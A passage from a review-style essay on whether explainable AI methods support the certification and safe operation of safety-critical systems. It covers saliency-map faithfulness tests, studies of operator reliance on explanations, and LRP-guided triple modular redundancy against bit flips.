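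An outside guard can still reduce the burden on testing, and more directly than explaining the network does, provided that somebody can build the guard and measure its coverage. If it catches 99% of the detector's misses, the detector can miss a hundred times as often without making the whole system less reliable, and testing may be able to confirm that higher miss rate.

### What a heat map leaves out

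A heat map shows which parts of an image the network used as evidence but, as Fresz and colleagues note, it doesn't show whether the network used their form or their texture. A bright patch over a road worker's legs could mean that the detector has learned the shape of legs, or that it has learned striped trousers. Only a detector that has learned the shape is likely to recognise someone in plain jeans.

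*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between what common explanation methods provide and what safety standards call for. The standards call for a chain of cause and effect, for example from glare, through a model error, to a car that fails to brake. SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, returns a ranked list of those inputs. Even a good ranking doesn't show which factor caused which.

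The team, all employees of the chip company NVIDIA, derived 19 criteria from four safety documents. They then judged whether the outputs of six explanation methods could meet each criterion in principle. SHAP failed nine, and Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, failed fourteen. Structural causal models, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects, failed none. The team did its own scoring and interpreted "causal" in a strict statistical sense, which favours causal models. A causal model could score well with its arrows pointing the wrong way, because the scoring did not check whether the content was correct.

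One of Fresz and colleagues' interviewees went further and argued that only the complete calculation from input to output truly explains an AI system. On this view, anything shorter is at best a justification after the fact, like the reasons people give for snap decisions. This seems too strict. "The detector responds to the shadow" omits nearly all of the arithmetic, but it can still be true and useful to a developer. The second premise is reasonable if it means that specific questions, such as what the detector responds to, can be answered.

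### Testing whether explanations are faithful

The best-known tests of faithfulness changed how researchers evaluate heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A map that explains how images relate to their correct labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

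Grad-CAM and simple gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A person who sees the outline of a pedestrian in such a map may conclude that the network has recognised one. Results for some other methods were mixed, because randomisation scrambled the positive and negative contributions but left the object's outline visible.

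*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. It trained networks to identify one object in images that contained several, and Guided Backpropagation passed this modified check. Passing is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since the map can change with the network's weights and still misrepresent what they do.

Later tests change the image and measure how the model's score responds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness: the explanation must predict what happens when the input changes, and the model must have learned to handle such changes. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure tiny changes while people care about large ones, and methods that remove parts of the input fail the second. If an engineer covers a pedestrian's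 legs with a grey square, the score may drop because the legs are gone or because the network was never trained on pedestrians partly covered by grey squares.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The toy detector from the section on explanations shows how two measures can disagree. It gives a score of 0.9 if it sees a head, legs or both, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose an image contains both, and the explanation for its score is "the head". Sufficiency is measured by keeping only the head. The score stays at 0.9, so the explanation counts as perfect. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing the head. The score still stays at 0.9 because the legs remain, so the explanation counts as worthless.

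Even a single measure can reverse its ranking. Infidelity, the third measure, is the average squared difference between the drop in score that an explanation predicts and the actual drop. One explanation of the toy detector gave both patches a contribution of 0, and the surrogate gave each 0.4.

| Changes to the image | Error if both contributions are 0 | Error if both are 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the head; hide the legs | 0 | 0.16 |
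| Hide the head; hide the legs; hide both | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single idea that leaves several choices open, and that evaluators must justify those choices by how the explanation will be used. An assessor concerned about pedestrians half hidden by parked cars has a reason to hide one patch at a time. A developer who wants to know everything the detector depends on should also hide both patches together.

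Other results from 2026 are hardly more encouraging:

- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of a model with what happened when researchers adjusted those features directly. For a simple linear classifier built on the features, the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and practically none with its direction.
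- *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, warns that results depend on how large the altered patches are, what replaces them and which class's score the test tracks.
- *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) addresses training that makes heat maps fall more neatly on the right object. As its title indicates, a neater map is not necessarily a more faithful one.

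The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observed that engineers lacked concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct. They now have many measures of correctness, but no agreement on which to use. An assessor therefore has to establish the third premise for the particular method, network and question.

### Models that are their own explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem of faithfulness by using models that are interpretable by design, so that people can read the calculation itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be as complicated as the model. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user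 may not know which cases those are.

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black-box models, at least for data whose columns have a clear meaning, though many engineers assume they are. One of her examples is a three-line rule based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US courts.

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group also built a network that identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and it can display these comparisons as its reasons. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) reported that the network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks.

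That loss is modest for naming birds but could be large for a braking system. SMIRK's detector missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres before the team added its filter. Losing one percentage point would raise this to 1.18%, more than six times as many misses. The bird network is also only partly readable, because a large neural network still determines which parts look alike. If a detector displayed a traffic cone as the reason for reporting a pedestrian, the engineer would still not know why it had matched the two.

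Rudin's advice is easiest to follow for the parts of the brake that don't process images, such as the time-to-collision rule, which is already readable. Several of Fresz and colleagues' interviewees also recommended simple, interpretable models wherever possible. The 2019 figures are too old to establish what trade-offs an interpretable pedestrian detector would involve today.

### From single images to every road

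An explanation of one output covers one image. SMIRK's verification used 208,884 images, so an assessor who spent ten seconds on each heat map would need 580 hours. Those heat maps would cover only images on which the detector's performance was already known, whereas the fourth premise concerns untested images.

Conventional software testing generalizes from tested inputs to untested ones by relying on what one of Fresz and colleagues' interviewees called the uniformity hypothesis. Engineers group inputs that the software should treat alike and test a few from each group. In SMIRK's time-to-collision check, the comparison in the code justifies the groups. Nobody knows how to find such groups reliably for a neural network, since two images that look alike to a person may produce different outputs.

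An explanation could supply the groups if it described the model's behaviour on all inputs. The toy detector's rule does this in one sentence. Fresz and colleagues' interviewees mostly thought such complete explanations were unattainable for real networks. Some were hopeful about newer methods that describe a network in terms of human concepts such as "striped", or that trace its internal computations.

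*Explainable AI* suggests comparing explanations with known laws, such as the conservation laws of physics. An engineer could reject an airflow model if its explanation implied that air disappears. This check may work well for engines and wings, but no comparable law describes what pedestrians look like.

A more modest option is to sort heat maps by computer. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues grouped maps by similarity, so that a person could examine a few typical strategies instead of thousands of images. This reveals the strategies a network uses often, but it misses one that appears only with reflective strips if no image in the collection contains them.

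### From an explanation to a failure rate

Even if an assessor has a faithful explanation that covers the whole operating domain, and finds the reasons for the network's outputs sensible, there is no accepted method for turning that judgement into a failure rate, so how much more confidence it justifies is unclear.

Conservative Bayesian inference can use explanations as evidence. It starts from the assessor's confidence θ that the failure rate is far below the required limit λ, and a favourable review of explanations could raise θ. Suppose reviewers would approve 90% of networks with such a low failure rate and 20% of the others (both figures are invented). Approval is then 4.5 times as likely for a network with the low rate, so it raises a θ of 50% to 4.5/5.5, or 82%. By the formula in the previous section, the failure-free driving needed falls from about 3.0/λ to 1.5/λ. If λ is 10⁻⁸ failures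 an hour, one car would still have to drive for about 17,000 years without failure.

The main difficulty is measuring the 90% and the 20%. Someone would have to try the review on many networks and know which ones are excellent, meaning here that they fail less than once in ten billion hours. Testing can't identify such networks, so engineers turned to explanations. The experiment is feasible for less demanding targets, because researchers can plant defects in networks and count how many the reviewers find.

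According to two of the interviewees, certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence fits the standard and assume that the evidence itself is correct. But an explanation method can produce incorrect evidence even when the manufacturer is honest. Fresz and colleagues also cite research showing that people can make established methods produce almost any explanation they like, which a dishonest manufacturer could exploit.

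The experts who favoured explanations did not dispute most of this. They argued that explanations had helped them find problems early, that certification is meant to prevent harmful defects, and that explanations should therefore count as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proof.

### Finding faults: a watermark on horse photographs

They argue that explainability helps with fault removal. The best-known case is again from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who examined an image classifier using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a classifier's score back to the pixels. On photographs of horses, the heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark. Many of the horse pictures in the training data carried it, and the classifier had learned to use it. When they removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture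 of a car, the classifier reported a horse.

Accuracy on the test images hadn't exposed the problem, because those images carried the watermark too. A pedestrian detector could learn a similar shortcut if every training image with a pedestrian came from the same camera. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* cites work that found a shortcut of this kind in a widely used set of brain tumour scans.

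*Feature salience* (2026) disputes the wider lesson that many people draw from the horse photographs. It argues that a strongly highlighted feature need not be informative for the task, and that visual prominence drives much of what these maps show. A map might therefore highlight a watermark that the classifier did not use. This is a good reason not to trust the map by itself, but Lapuschkin and colleagues used it only to suggest where to look, then removed and inserted the watermark and showed that the classifier depended on it.

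The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests heat maps on a shortcut that its readers plant themselves. They add a small white square to the corner of every car picture in the training data and none of the cat pictures. When a test image contained the square, the brightest point of the gradient map fell on it 96% of the time, and that of the Grad-CAM map 100%. When the square was absent, Grad-CAM still pointed to the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map. The readers knew where to look, which made the test easier than checking a real pedestrian detector, for which nobody has a list of shortcuts.

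### Predicting where the detector will fail

Explanations can also help with fault forecasting. Suppose heat maps suggest that a pedestrian detector relies mostly on legs. An assessor could predict that it will miss people in long coats, people in wheelchairs and people standing behind parked cars, and then stage encounters with each group. About 300 encounters with one group without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that group is below 1%. If the detector misses people, the developer has found a fault to remove.

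This use is much less sensitive to unfaithful explanations. If the map was wrong about the legs, the team has wasted some time on the test track, but the safety case still rests on the test results. In the original argument, the same mistake would have created unjustified confidence. The main danger is that a reassuring map leads the team to skip a test it would otherwise have run.

This leaves a weaker argument, that explanations can make a system more dependable by helping engineers find faults and choose tests. Confidence in the system still has to come from the tests and from well-understood parts around the network. For this argument to hold, explanations only need to be right often enough to be worth following up, even if they don't cover every road or yield a failure rate. A development team can check this by counting how many of the suspicions prompted by explanations turn out to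 be true.

The other two means of dependability, fault prevention and fault tolerance, benefit less directly. Explanations can help prevent faults when a shortcut found in one detector becomes a data requirement for the next. They can help with fault tolerance only if they reach someone who can still intervene. A braking car leaves no time for that. A doctor reading a scan may have enough time, but the benefit still depends on whether explanations actually help people notice errors.

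### After a crash

Crash investigators look for the cause of a known failure, so they don't need an explanation of how the system behaves on every road. They can learn a lot from a good record of the crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change discarded the history of her movement, so the system failed to predict her path. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators could establish all this without explaining any neural network, but they would have had to look inside one to find out why the classification kept changing.

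Priyadershi and colleagues tested how well current methods answer such questions. They took 1,996 real driving clips, disturbed the images in seven ways, such as fog, darkness and excessive brightness, and ran them through a system that plans a car's path and states its reasons in words. In one clip, extra brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible factors, the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause, and the system's stated reasons didn't change.

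Across all comparable failures, SHAP placed the true disturbance among its top five factors 53% of the time. A program trained to diagnose the cause from the system's later signals was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the most common cause would have been. The causal model, which nominally had the best score, found a path from disturbance to driving error for only three of the seven disturbances in the main analysis, and for four with a less strict statistical threshold.

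Only the simplest method, running the same clip with and without the disturbance and comparing the results, detected an effect for all seven. Investigators can run the same kind of counterfactual test on a recording from a crashed car, but they still have to think of the right change to make. A ranked list from SHAP may be a reasonable place to look for candidates.

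## Whether explanations help operators rely on a system correctly

A pilot, air traffic controller or doctor deciding whether to follow a system's advice has much less time to study an explanation than a crash investigator, who can spend weeks on one. The usual argument for showing operators explanations is that they will follow the system when its reasons are good and overrule it when its reasons are bad. Explanations would then contribute to fault tolerance. Rules that require human oversight of AI depend on a similar assumption.

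### Trust, reliance and correct decisions

Researchers test this claim with three measures: people's stated trust, usually from a questionnaire; their reliance, such as how often they accept the system's advice; and how often the final decision is correct. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

Trust is a poor substitute for dependability and explainability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers on a trust scale and how often they followed an AI system's advice, so stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

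Trust can also change even when performance stays the same. In an experiment in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), participants rated a self-driving car that explained its actions. Their average confidence in its driving was 5.16 when the explanations were accurate and 2.84 when they contained many errors, although the car drove equally well.

Many studies of explanations nevertheless measure only attitudes. Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reported that explanations increased their trust in a model's predictions, but this doesn't show that they would reject a wrong prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, 2026) studied the effect of heat maps on controllers' workload, acceptance and intention to use the system, but a controller could score well on all three while following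 bad advice.

### A thousand alerts

Researchers need to count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose, for example, an operator handles 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 855 | 890 |
| Right alerts rejected | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong alerts rejected | 50 | 20 |
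| Correct decisions | 905 | 910 |

With explanations, the operator makes five more correct decisions but accepts 80 wrong alerts instead of 50. Someone who accepted every alert without checking it would make 900 correct decisions, and the explanations have mostly made the operator more inclined to do the same.

The change prevents 35 mistaken rejections and causes 30 mistaken acceptances, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong alert is more than about 1.17 times (35/30) as bad as rejecting a right one. The result also depends on the system's accuracy. If only 700 of the alerts were right and the operator's acceptance rates for right and wrong alerts were unchanged, explanations would reduce correct decisions from 815 to 752.

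### Controlled experiments and meta-analyses

A recent experiment found a milder version of this pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone received advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars, and half also received written explanations. Those with explanations accepted correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9%) but rejected wrong advice about as often (37.7%, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance).

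Explanations improved participants' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, mainly by reducing under-reliance. Participants rejected correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice, so almost anything that made them accept more advice would have raised their scores. Even the best group was right only 67% of the time, and its members would have done better by always following the AI.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether these verdicts agreed or not. Participants still took agreement as confirmation, while disagreement did not affect their decisions. Overall, showing the separate verdicts reduced how often participants rejected wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. A display reporting that camera and radar agree could mislead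 an operator in the same way if both sensors tend to fail in the same conditions.

Meta-analyses combine many such experiments and often express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The improvement over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations. That comparison is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

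*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares AI advice with and without explanations. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by g = 0.09. In the used-car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, an effect of that size would be about one percentage point.

The true effect may be even smaller. Haag found an effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

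### Radiologists, pilots and air traffic controllers

Used-car buyers have no training in checking a machine's work, so experiments with professionals are more relevant to safety-critical jobs. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In this study, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases with advice from GPT-4, now several generations old. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

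Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures give this only limited support. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they didn't. When they saw a third format, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, they adopted a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases.

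The model's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% compared with 75%). The results still favoured the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the team looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, it found no significant benefit. That restriction also removed cases in which the AI's help could have made the most difference, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

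Heat maps added little to AI predictions in a study of 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons interpreted 82.5% of brain scans correctly by themselves, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this study among the more reliable in its field.

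A wrong recommendation can also lower accuracy more than a correct one raises it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists became 3% more accurate when the AI was right and 7% less accurate when it was wrong.

In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024), 32 pilots chose where to divert in simulated emergencies. In one scenario, the support system recommended Hanover because it had no information about the heavy traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support.

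The recommendations came with coloured highlights showing each airport's drawbacks, but the highlights couldn't show any that were missing from the system's data. They also gave minor problems too much prominence. One pilot, in a group that had highlights but no recommendations, looked at Hanover partly because the system had marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, though the pilot considered that runway fine. The experiment was small and did not test recommendations without highlights, so we can't tell how much the highlights contributed.

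*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations in which a system advised 34 air traffic controllers how to turn aircraft that were on course to come too close. The system showed the new heading alone, the heading with a diagram of headings to avoid, or the heading with both the diagram and a written reason. The extra information had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to accept the advice less often when they had more information.

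Westin and colleagues suggest that the details helped controllers notice when the system planned a different separation between aircraft than they preferred. They conclude that explanations should aim for understanding rather than greater acceptance. This seems right, but their experiment compared the advice with controllers' preferences, so it can't show whether the controllers were right to reject it.

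### When an explanation is worth checking

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes much less effort than redoing the task. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. An air traffic controller who reads that two aircraft will pass within three miles of each other can measure this on the radar display. A radiologist who sees a bright patch on a heat map, however, still has to read the scan to tell whether it is a tumour.

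Suppose, hypothetically, that one piece of advice in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each missed error adds ten minutes of work. Checking then avoids an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 600 = 48 seconds of extra work per piece of advice. Checking an explanation for 20 seconds therefore saves time overall, but checking the advice by redoing a two-minute task does not. If only one piece of advice in a thousand is wrong, the average saving falls to about half a second, and even the 20-second check takes more time than it saves.

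In a safety-critical job, an error can kill someone, so checking may be worthwhile even if errors are very rare. But an operator who has never seen the system fail has little reason to feel that checking matters, and may stop reading the explanations.

To benefit from explanations, people may also need to learn whether their answers were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). When participants received explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.3). With explanations but no such feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

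The first figure is tentative, because it comes from only 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. No study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Still, the idea is plausible, since people can't learn which explanations tend to accompany errors if they never find out about the errors. Doctors sometimes get such feedback from later tests, but drivers get hardly any from an emergency brake that may act once in several years.

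### No time to read

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported over-reliance particularly when clinicians had little time or found the explanations highly reassuring. Explanations also slowed people down or added to their mental load in some studies, according to *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*.

Emergency braking leaves no time for an explanation, since the car in the running example has only about two seconds before it must brake fully. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that drivers of automated cars from four manufacturers took 0.83 to 3.10 seconds on average to take back control, depending on the manufacturer. After 3.10 seconds, the car would already have hit the pedestrian. Reading and judging a message would take even longer.

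Explanations of the brake's decisions are therefore useful mainly to engineers and crash investigators.

Operators in other jobs can do some of the reading in advance. Some of Zhang et al.'s pilots had a display that let them use normal flight to prepare for a possible emergency. When a passenger fell ill, pilots with both this display and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner, on average, than those with recommendations alone. Each group had only eight pilots, so the difference could be due to chance. The preparation helped less when the emergency was not the kind the pilots had planned for.

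In air traffic control, *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) recommends giving information at quiet times when no aircraft are in conflict. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) finds that controllers most clearly need explanations when they have to document their decisions or write reports, usually after the event.

Controllers can also use explanations to help developers find faults in a system. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched an AI agent called Hawk direct simulated traffic while a display showed which aircraft it was treating as relevant. They noticed that Hawk gave too much weight to the risk of a fast aircraft catching up with a slower one when their speeds differed by only 12 knots. The controllers could look for faults in the agent's reasoning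 because no one had to accept or reject an instruction in time to prevent a collision.

### Confidence, limits and practice

A confidence score is much quicker to read than an explanation. In the example of 1,000 alerts, suppose the system marks 200 as uncertain, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The operator accepts the other 800 and examines the 200, judging 90% of them correctly. The operator then makes 960 correct decisions and accepts only 28 wrong alerts, which is far better than the results with explanations. The improvement depends on the invented assumption that the system marks most of its wrong alerts as uncertain.

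Experiments have not shown such a large benefit. Berger and colleagues report that, in the 2024 meta-analysis, neither displayed confidence nor explanations led people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. A pedestrian detector also can't display a confidence score for a pedestrian it misses completely, because it draws no box to score.

Stated operating limits can cover some of these cases. A driver who knows that the brake may miss people at night can drive more carefully without waiting for a warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends telling clinicians about a system's intended use, limitations and uncertainty. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a control task. But general limits don't identify which piece of advice is wrong.

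Operators can also form their own opinion before they see the system's. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the system. Cognitive forcing, a method of the first kind, makes people think before they can accept advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Of Zhang et al.'s eight pilots who received only recommendations, three made their own assessment instead of starting from the system's suggestions. Two of those three considered the traffic in Hanover, and none of the other five did.

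Training is harder to assess, because the best evidence for it is indirect. If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, operators should practise on cases where they soon learn whether the system was right. A simulator can include far more wrong alerts than operators would meet at work, and show them afterwards which alerts were wrong. The same sessions can test a proposed explanation or confidence display, as long as trainers count how often operators accept wrong alerts separately from how often they reject correct ones.

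## Explainability used to design fault-tolerant chips

Some chip designers use explanation scores to decide which parts of a neural network to protect against bit flips. Unlike explanations meant for operators, these scores are useful without anyone reading them. Other designers start with a model simple enough for people to read and study whether it also tolerates faults well.

### Three copies and a vote

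Triple modular redundancy (TMR) keeps three copies of something and takes a majority vote, usually bit by bit. If each stored bit is wrong with probability q, the vote fails only when at least two of the three copies are wrong. The probability of that is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 3q².

At q = 10⁻⁴, this is 3 × 10⁻⁸, more than three thousand times lower than q, provided the copies fail independently and the voting circuit works.

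Storing two extra copies of every weight adds 200% to the memory needed. With 8-bit weights, SMIRK's detector would need 180 megabits instead of 60. Storing three copies of only 1% of the weights would add 1.2 megabits, but the designer would have to pick the right 1%.

Testing every weight by fault injection takes too long. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues (2024) count 640 million possible single-bit flips in the convolution layers of one well-known image classifier, and 2.4 billion in those of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Designers therefore want a score that is quick to calculate for every weight.

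### Layer-wise relevance propagation

One candidate is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that exposed the watermark on the horse photographs. It starts with the network's output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that produced it. Neuron j passes to neuron i in the layer below the share

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is what neuron i contributed to it (its output times the connecting weight), and z_j is the sum of all such contributions.

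Suppose two neurons with outputs 4 and 1 feed a third through weights of 0.2 and 0.4. They contribute 0.8 and 0.4, for a total of 1.2. If the third neuron has a relevance of 1.2, it passes 0.8 back to the first neuron and 0.4 to the second. These numbers can also score the two weights. The smaller weight scores twice as high because a stronger signal passes through it, whereas a ranking by size would put the larger weight first.

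The basic rule can produce very large positive and negative relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. In the right column of the four-cell array, the contributions are −12 and 10, so the total is −2. The first input then gets six times the relevance of the output, and the second gets minus five times. One variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the total to avoid dividing by a number near zero. Another, LRP-γ, gives positive weights more influence.

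### Tripling one weight in a hundred

Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, score every weight with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and triplicate the top 1%. They tested this on two old image classifiers, AlexNet with handwritten digits (MNIST) and VGG16 with small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For comparison, they also chose weights at random and by size.

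They first injected faults into the weights that each method had chosen. Faults in the LRP weights lowered accuracy most, faults in the largest weights lowered it moderately, and faults in random weights lowered it least. They then triplicated the 1% of weights that each method had chosen and injected faults again. AlexNet lost at most 2% of its accuracy when the LRP weights were protected. Its accuracy fell below 30% when the largest weights were protected, and lower still when random weights were protected.

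A further test measured the extra memory each method needed to keep the loss within 5% at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴. Choosing weights by size required 21% for AlexNet and 16% for VGG16, compared with a reported 1% for LRP. Because triplication adds two copies of each chosen weight, the LRP figure should actually be 2%, which is still one hundredth of the extra memory needed for full triplication.

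The paper also claims that reliability, meaning accuracy with faults present, improves by over 60% for AlexNet at that error rate. It doesn't show the calculation, but the gap between the LRP result and the result for the largest weights is about that size.

### Bit 29 and bit 30

These results depend heavily on which bit the faults flip. The published algorithm always flips bit 29, the second-highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number. This makes a typical weight smaller, as it did for the weight of 0.5 in the section on hardware faults. Soroush and colleagues, however, describe the flip as a significant disturbance and give an example of a bit flip that makes a number larger, from 0101 to 1101.

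A weight smaller than 2 has an exponent field of at most 127, or 01111111 in binary. Bit 30 is therefore 0, and bit 29 is 1 unless the weight is below about 10⁻¹⁹. Flipping bit 29 from 1 to 0 divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which makes it almost zero. Flipping bit 30 multiplies a weight below 1 by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The table shows both flips in the three-neuron example, with an extra, almost silent input added:

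| Input | Weight | Relevance | Total after flipping bit 29 (normally 1.2) | Total after flipping bit 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1.2 | 3.4 × 10³² |

Flipping bit 29 removes a connection, and the total drops by exactly that connection's relevance. In a deep network the match is only approximate, but LRP is clearly well suited to predicting this kind of damage. It is nearly useless for bit 30, because flipping that bit makes even the lowest-ranked connection produce an enormous number. A scheme that protects the top 1% of connections would leave that one exposed.

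Measurements agree with this arithmetic. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 networks and counted a flip as harmful if it lowered the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In the five networks where they compared the two flip directions, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. Flips in bits 29 to 27 mostly had little effect, because those bits are already 1 in any weight between about 0.00003 and 2. (They count bits from 1, so their "31st bit" is bit 30 here.) *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) also traces most harmful single-bit errors to bit 30.

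The results also depend on where the faults occurred. According to the algorithm, they occur only in the selected weights. If faults had hit only the weights each method protected, the voting would have corrected nearly all of them, and all three methods would have done well. Since two did badly, some faults must have hit weights they had left unprotected. If LRP had selected those weights, the comparison favoured LRP.

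A much harder test would spread faults over the whole network and all bit positions. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per bit would flip bit 30 in some 6,000 of them, nearly all unprotected. Even with the paper's formula, which divides the number of flips by the number of weights instead of bits, about 190 flips would hit bit 30. Hong and colleagues estimated that in nearly half of AlexNet's weights, one such flip is enough to do serious harm.

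In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on another image classifier, ResNet-50, using 16-bit numbers with the same exponent size as the 32-bit format. They flipped random bits in the weights and the values passed between layers. Most runs lost almost all accuracy at an error rate of 10⁻⁷, a thousand times lower than the rate in the AlexNet claim.

The AlexNet experiment is therefore evidence that LRP can find weights that a network needs to perform well. That is useful for pruning, where developers shrink a network by deleting the weights that matter least. The experiment is not evidence that protecting 1% of the weights makes a network safe from random bit flips.

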